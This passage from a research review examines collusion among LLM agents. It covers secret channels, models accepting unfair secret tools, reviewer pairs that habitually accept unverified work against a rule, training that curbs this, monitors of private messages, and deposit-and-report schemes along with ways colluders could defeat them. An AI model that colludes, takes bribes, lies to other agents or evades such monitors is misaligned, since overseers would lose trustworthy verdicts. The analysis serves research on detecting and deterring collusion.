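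Even the change in the messages is hard to interpret. In one private-channel example, an agent claims a task that suits its skills and suggests avoiding duplicates, as a good colleague would. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of having more room to talk. However, they checked the scores against three human readers, and GPT-5.4 agreed with the human consensus about as well as a single reader did.

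GPT-4.1-mini may be an exception. It had shown a large advantage in the main experiment, so the experimenters increased its runs from 10 to 50 and found an average gain of 2.18, with an interval from 0.07 to 4.30. They call this result exploratory because they chose the model for its high score.

Agents can also try to collude and fail. Kimi K2 agents told to collude planned in private but often didn't choose the actions that would have helped them, even when they moved first. In a simulated hospital, coalitions did much better if they included the agent that controlled shared supplies. An organiser who only reads messages would therefore overestimate the harm from some coalitions, and one who only looks at results would miss failed attempts that might succeed next time.

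### Accepting the means to collude

Nakamura and colleagues gave agents a private channel they hadn't asked for, but in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) let agents decide whether they wanted one. They offered twelve models either a secret channel or secret strategic hints, to share with one partner in a game against two others. In the standard offer, they told agents that the tool was secret and unfair to the other players. An agent that accepted chose a partner, and the tool worked only if the partner also agreed.

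Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. Only Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused, but their refusal depended on the wording:

| Share of offers accepted (channel / hints) | Qwen2.5-72B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer says the tool is secret and unfair | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% |
| Neutral wording, still private and exclusive | 58% / 90% | 100% / 49% | 100% / 100% |
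| Offer raises ethical concerns | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

Under the same neutral wording, the two models accepted harmless analysis and guidance tools at most 37% of the time, so they weren't just agreeing to any politely worded offer. Zeng and Rudzicz report the same dependence on wording in newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. A briber is unlikely to describe its own offer as unfair, so a model that passes a test with the blunt wording may still accept a real bribe.

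These rates probably exaggerate how readily the models cheat. The offer appeared to come from the game's designer, and when Zeng and Rudzicz removed that detail, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the channel fell from 100% to 52%. Without instructions to win, GPT-4.1 accepted the hints only 14% of the time, though the open models kept accepting them as before.

Collusion also requires a willing partner. GPT-4.1 accepted the hints every time, but 97% of the time it then invited Claude, which always refused, so only 3% of its offers led to a working alliance. A single reviewer that refuses can't stop a majority on a panel, but a briber risks being reported each time it approaches such a reviewer.

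Four small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters then played with the tools. In Liar's Bar, players put down cards face down and claim what they are, and only the next player may challenge a claim. With the secret channel, colluders challenged 30.7% of the time instead of 97.6%, and their average score rose from 10.3 to 31.8 points per game. Of 1,869 secret messages, 74% contained a promise not to challenge the partner.

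A promise like this is easy to police because everyone sees whether a player challenges. A secret ballot would remove that evidence. The game also encourages bluffing, so its players may not behave like reviewers whose job is to be accurate.

### When the reward stops or the partner changes

An organiser who discovers that two reviewers have been approving each other's work without reading it could stop rewarding them for it or replace one of them. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) used a game designed by Shi and colleagues to examine whether either response would help.

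Two agents each check whether a computer program contains a bug, and then judge whether the other did its check correctly. Under the rule, they may accept the other's work only after reading the complete log of the check. But a log has at least 2,000 characters, and the agents can send each other only two rounds of messages with 200 characters each, so the rule always requires them to reject. They earn 10 points whenever their verdict is correct, and because the other agent's work is usually correct, they learn that accepting it usually earns them the points.

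Cahyono counted an episode as collusive if both agents accepted without the log. As soon as a pair had done this twice, he saved its history, and then resumed the same history under different conditions. This gives every history its own control. There were 15 histories for each of three models:

| Share of later episodes in which both agents accepted | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
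|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops and the agents know it | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Reward continues, with an unexplained 10-point penalty | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops and both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Replacing one agent ended joint acceptance as long as no reward was paid, because the newcomer followed the rule. But the old agent still accepted unverified work in 73% of its verdicts for GPT-6-Luna, 99% for DeepSeek and 56% for Gemini. If the reward continued, the newcomer soon learned to accept as well. Within five episodes, joint acceptance had returned in 15 of 30 runs for GPT-6-Luna, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. For Gemini, it returned in 13 of 15 runs, compared with 4 of 15. DeepSeek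 pairs always relapsed, whether or not one agent was experienced. Using a different model for the newcomer didn't prevent relapse, which occurred in 69 of 90 runs.

To test whether the agents were simply repeating their earlier verdicts, Cahyono cut the histories off before the first joint acceptance, when the agents had mostly been rejecting, and changed the rule to allow verdicts based on a summary. The agents accepted in 88 of 90 first verdicts, so they weren't just following their past behavior. Their memory of why they had relaxed the rule seems to matter more. GPT-6-Luna stopped colluding when it lost its record of past chats, but no single part of the memory was essential in the other models.

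It's debatable whether all of this is collusion. Each verdict earns points for matching the truth, whatever the other agent decides, so A has a reason to accept even if B never does. GPT-6-Luna's agents made no explicit agreements. Their shared behavior looks more like a bad habit that each learned from the same feedback. The verdicts are also usually true, unlike in coordinated misreporting. Neither a secret ballot nor a ban on private messages would remove the habit, because it doesn't depend on a promise.

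The most effective remedy was to make the rule possible to follow. When Cahyono lifted the limit on messages and planted faulty work, agents that had been colluding accepted it in only 2 of 135 cases, and agents without memories never accepted it. Before looking for collusion, a panel's organiser should therefore check that reviewers can open the data and logs they are supposed to read.

### Training reviewers to wait for evidence

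Sometimes reviewers can't get the evidence, but the organiser still wants them to follow the rule. In *PROVE*, Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to follow it in such cases, using a version of the same game with ten episodes and five rounds of messages. The untrained model, Qwen3.6-27B, solves about 87% of its tasks, so a reviewer without the log can expect 8.7 points from accepting and 1.3 from rejecting.

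A larger penalty for accepting faulty work is a natural fix, but it depends on how good the workers are. Suppose a verdict earns 1 point if it is right and loses 1 if it is wrong, with an extra penalty λ for accepting faulty work. If the work is correct with probability *p*, accepting without evidence pays better unless λ is at least

(4*p* − 2) / (1 − *p*).

For *p* = 0.87, λ must be about 11. For *p* = 0.95 it must be 36, so more reliable workers require a much higher penalty. Luo and colleagues avoid this by rewarding the reviewer for the evidence behind its verdict:

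| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Full log arrived, work is correct | +1 | −1 |
| Full log arrived, work is faulty | −1 | +1 |
| Full log did not arrive | −1 | 0 |

Without the log, rejecting is now better at any value of *p*. With the log, a correct verdict earns more than refusing to look, so the model has no reason to reject everything. A simple text comparison, not another language model, checks whether the log arrived. These rewards apply only in training. During the game, the agents still see the original points and are told that their rejections were wrong.

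Luo and colleagues trained the model on 192 interactions of six episodes each and tested it on ten new task sequences:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes in which both agents accepted without the log | 65.0% | 1.0% |
| Verdicts that accepted without the log | 72.5% | 5.5% |
| Tasks solved correctly | 87.0% | 86.5% |

The agents' private notes suggest that training made the model less likely to relax the rule after hearing that a rejection was wrong, and less likely to act on the notes in which it did. The untrained model wrote a note relaxing the rule in 78% of cases, and 72% of those notes led it to accept next time. The trained model wrote such notes in 32% of cases and acted on 9% of them.

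Training the model only to review, with no reward for solving tasks, made it worse at its own tasks and more likely to collude. After four rounds of training, it got 80.8% of tasks right, compared with 86.7% for the full method, and colluded in 25.0% of episodes, compared with 8.3%.

The training still worked when the rule was reworded and when messages were limited to 100 or 400 characters. It also worked when only one of the two agents was trained. That agent accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, while its untrained partner still did so in 69.0%. Training some of a panel's reviewers could therefore help, though in a panel of five, three reviewers that accept whatever they receive would still outvote two trained ones.

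The results are less clear when the log can be sent. The trained model still accepted without the complete log in 33.0% of verdicts, down from 47.5%. Most of these acceptances followed a log that was nearly complete or that arrived in a slightly different format, so the strict text comparison overstates the problem. But a reviewer has no other copy to compare the log with, and a worker could send a convincing fake.

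PROVE also leads the trained reviewer to reject nearly all work when no log can arrive, even though 87% of that work is correct. Luo and colleagues tested only one model, on the same types of tasks it had trained on, and did not offer it bribes. A reviewer trained to distrust missing evidence may still sell its vote on a submission it has read in full.

### Watching the private channel

Two of the deterrents that Nakamura and colleagues tested don't require any training. In one, they told pairs of GPT-5.4-mini agents to collude, and another copy of the model read their private messages. Whenever it noticed the pair dividing tasks, it posted a report on the public board. Over 40 paired runs, the pair's average advantage fell from 3.80 to 0.42.

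In the other test, agents lied about whether another agent was available. When the experimenters gave every agent a reliable record of availability, the share that believed the lie fell from 8 of 40 to none, although the liars kept trying.

An organiser may not be able to use either remedy. The monitor could read the private channel, but reviewers with different owners can talk elsewhere. The record settled the disputed fact, but a panel usually meets because nobody has such a record. A record can still help with smaller claims, for example that reviewer C has run the code.

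### Paying colluders to report one another

An organiser who can't see a deal can pay someone inside it to reveal it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Secret*, designed such a scheme for robots and other agents that share physical work:

1. Every agent pays a deposit *D* when it joins.
2. An agent that has joined a secret deal can report it anonymously to the system's manager, before the deal does any damage. It puts down a further deposit of *D* with its report.
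3. The manager watches whether the accused agents do what the report predicted.
4. If they do, they lose their deposits and the reporter receives them. If they don't, the reporter loses the deposit it put down with the report.

In a deal between *n* agents, the reporter gains the deposits of the *n* − 1 others. To make reporting worthwhile, this has to exceed what the agent would gain from the deal, *G*:

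(*n* − 1) × *D* > *G*.

In the panel of five, suppose the submitter splits its whole gain of 1,000 units equally among A, B and C. Each gets about 333 units, so 2*D* must be above 333 and each deposit above about 167. That is far less than the 3,000 units needed when a later dispute had only a one in ten chance of exposing the deal. The lower figure depends on the assumption that a reporter can always prove its case.

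The reporter signs with a *ring signature*, which shows that an agent on a list signed the message without revealing which one. It also sends a *key image*, a kind of nullifier computed from its private key, so that the manager can detect a second report from the same agent. However, the formula for the key image contains no case number, and the manager rejects repeated key images. As described, an agent can therefore report only once with the same key, and after that it can join new deals with no incentive to report them. Adding a case number to the formula's hash, as Semaphore does with the poll id, would fix this.

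Liu and colleagues tested the scheme in a simulation with ten agents, in which a task paid 100. With no deposit, all agents colluded. With a deposit of 1,000 and the least random setting, agents based on Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped colluding completely, while DeepSeek-V3.2 agents needed a deposit of 2,000. Settings with more randomness required deposits of up to 4,000.

At a deposit of 1,000, 63% of DeepSeek agents colluded when reports were anonymous and 85% when they weren't. Without the reward, GPT-5.4's collusion rate at a deposit of 500 rose from 53% to 67%, and DeepSeek's rate climbed back to 53% at a deposit of 4,000.

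Other results in the same paper are weaker evidence about deterrence. In the runs that measured how many tasks the whole group completed, the experimenters decided in advance that one colluder would report. Those runs show that the group recovers after a report, but not that an agent would choose to make one. In a comparison with two rival defences, the scheme scores 100% on all eight sets of questions, on the reasoning that it prevents attacks before they start.

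### Gaps in the proof

Liu and colleagues claim to prove that every rational colluder will report if the deposit is large enough. Their formula for the deposit leaves something out. Let *M* be the number of tasks, *u* the profit on each, *c* the cost of doing one and *k* the number of tasks that a colluder gets paid for without doing them. If *n* colluders take all the tasks, each of them earns

(*M* / *n*) × *u* + *k* × *c*.

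For the reward to match this amount, the deposit must be at least the amount divided by *n* − 1. Liu and colleagues simplify the requirement to *D* ≥ (*M* / 2) × *u*, which assumes two colluders and omits the saved effort, *k* × *c*.

For example, suppose 100 tasks each pay 10 units and cost 6, for a profit of 4. Two colluders split the tasks evenly, and each skips 20 of its 50, so each earns 50 × 4 + 20 × 6 = 320 units. The simplified formula sets the deposit at only 200, so a colluder that reports the other earns 200, less than it would by colluding. Even if it also earned 40 units by doing a tenth of the tasks honestly, its total would be only 240. With three colluders, a deposit of 200 would be enough, because the full formula then requires only about 127.

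The simulation doesn't test this formula. With 1,000 tasks at 100 units each and no cost of working, the formula would require a deposit of 50,000, but most agents stopped colluding at 4,000 or less. This may be because colluders in the simulation couldn't take every task. The models may also have reacted to the warning about penalties instead of working out what paid best.

The proof also treats every reporter as receiving the full reward, although the manager pays only for the first valid report. Suppose A, B and C each have a deposit of 200 and all rush to report their deal. The fastest gains 400 and the other two lose 200 each, for an average of zero. Reporting is still better than staying silent, since a silent colluder will lose 200 once the others report. But the agents would do better not to join the deal, a choice the proof leaves out. The scheme therefore still discourages deals,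 mainly because any partner might report them. It also gives an agent a reason to propose a deal just to report it.

The reporter is less anonymous than the proof suggests. Liu and colleagues put the chance of identifying the reporter at one in ten, because ten agents could have signed. But the other colluders know that the report must have come from someone in their group. In a deal between five agents, each member that did not report has only four suspects. In a deal between two, the partner knows who reported, so a reviewer that expects to meet the same partner again may keep quiet for fear of retaliation.

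Colluders can punish a reporter without knowing who it is. Members of a deal could each put down a deposit of their own, and a smart contract could destroy all of these deposits whenever the manager penalises any member. Liu and colleagues consider deals in which an informer would lose such a deposit, and argue that anonymity prevents this because nobody knows whose deposit to take. That argument doesn't hold if every deposit is destroyed. Suppose A, B and C each stand to gain 333 units from their deal and could earn 400 by reporting it. An extra deposit of 70 units each would make reporting the worse choice.

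### Checking a report about a vote

The scheme works only if the manager can recognise collusion. This is fairly easy when one robot blocks another's path, but harder when an agent votes to accept, because the vote may be honest.

Reviewer A could falsely report a deal with B and C to accept a certain submission. If the submission is correct, and B and C each recognise this 90% of the time, both vote to accept 81% of the time. A manager who only checks whether the prediction came true would then confirm the report. A gains 2*D* with probability 0.81 and loses *D* with probability 0.19, an average gain of 1.43*D*. Liu and colleagues argue that a large deposit deters false reports, but the reward grows with the deposit. False reports become unprofitable only if the manager confirms a false report about *n* colluders less than one time in *n*.

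A secret ballot makes checking even harder. If B and C used MACI's anonymous joining, even the coordinator would not know how they voted. Rewards for reporting work better with a secret ballot if they are given for evidence of the offer, such as a signed message from the submitter, rather than for predictions of how others will vote. The manager could then confirm the report without seeing any ballots.

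Rewards also can't prevent two of the other causes of a false verdict. A single owner of B, C and D won't report itself, since that would only move deposits between its own accounts. Reviewers that share a blind spot have no collusion to report.

### Receipt-free ballots remain untested on AI agents

No published experiment appears to have tested language-model agents with a receipt-free ballot, although one may have gone unnoticed. The bribes in Kleros's trial went to human jurors whose votes became public. DeepMind's swarm had message boards but no ballots, the deceivers in the peer prediction tests didn't coordinate, and the studies of conformity had no briber.

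The missing experiment matters because MACI deters buyers only if sellers sometimes take the money and vote as they like. Language models might do this more readily than people, or training may have taught them to keep agreements. In Li and colleagues' simulated conferences, DeepSeek agents honoured most of their pacts. If models sold votes and nearly always delivered them, a briber could buy votes under MACI without proof of how they were cast.

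A basic version of the test wouldn't be difficult. An experimenter could give a panel of five models a set of flawed results with known answers, let another model offer bribes, and compare three conditions:

- The briber sees every vote.
- The briber sees only the verdict.
- The briber sees a vote that the reviewer may have secretly cancelled, as in MACI.

The experimenter would record how often reviewers take the bribe, how often those that take it vote as promised, and how much the briber will pay in later rounds. A control group without bribes would show how many flawed results the panel accepts by mistake. Distinguishing a 30% rate of sold votes from a 20% rate would require about 290 independent offers per condition, at a two-sided 5% significance level and 80% power.

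Such a test wouldn't need working cryptography, because at this stage only the reviewers' and the briber's beliefs about the ballot matter. Testing whether agents can get around the ballot, for example by using trusted hardware to prove how they voted, would require the real protocol.

The collusion experiments suggest that the test should word the bribe in several ways, including one that doesn't sound like a bribe, because acceptance depends so much on wording. The test should also include reviewers that have already sold votes in open ballots. Cahyono's agents kept up a habit after the reward for it had ended, so a panel that switches to secret ballots after a scandal might keep voting as if the briber could still see its votes.
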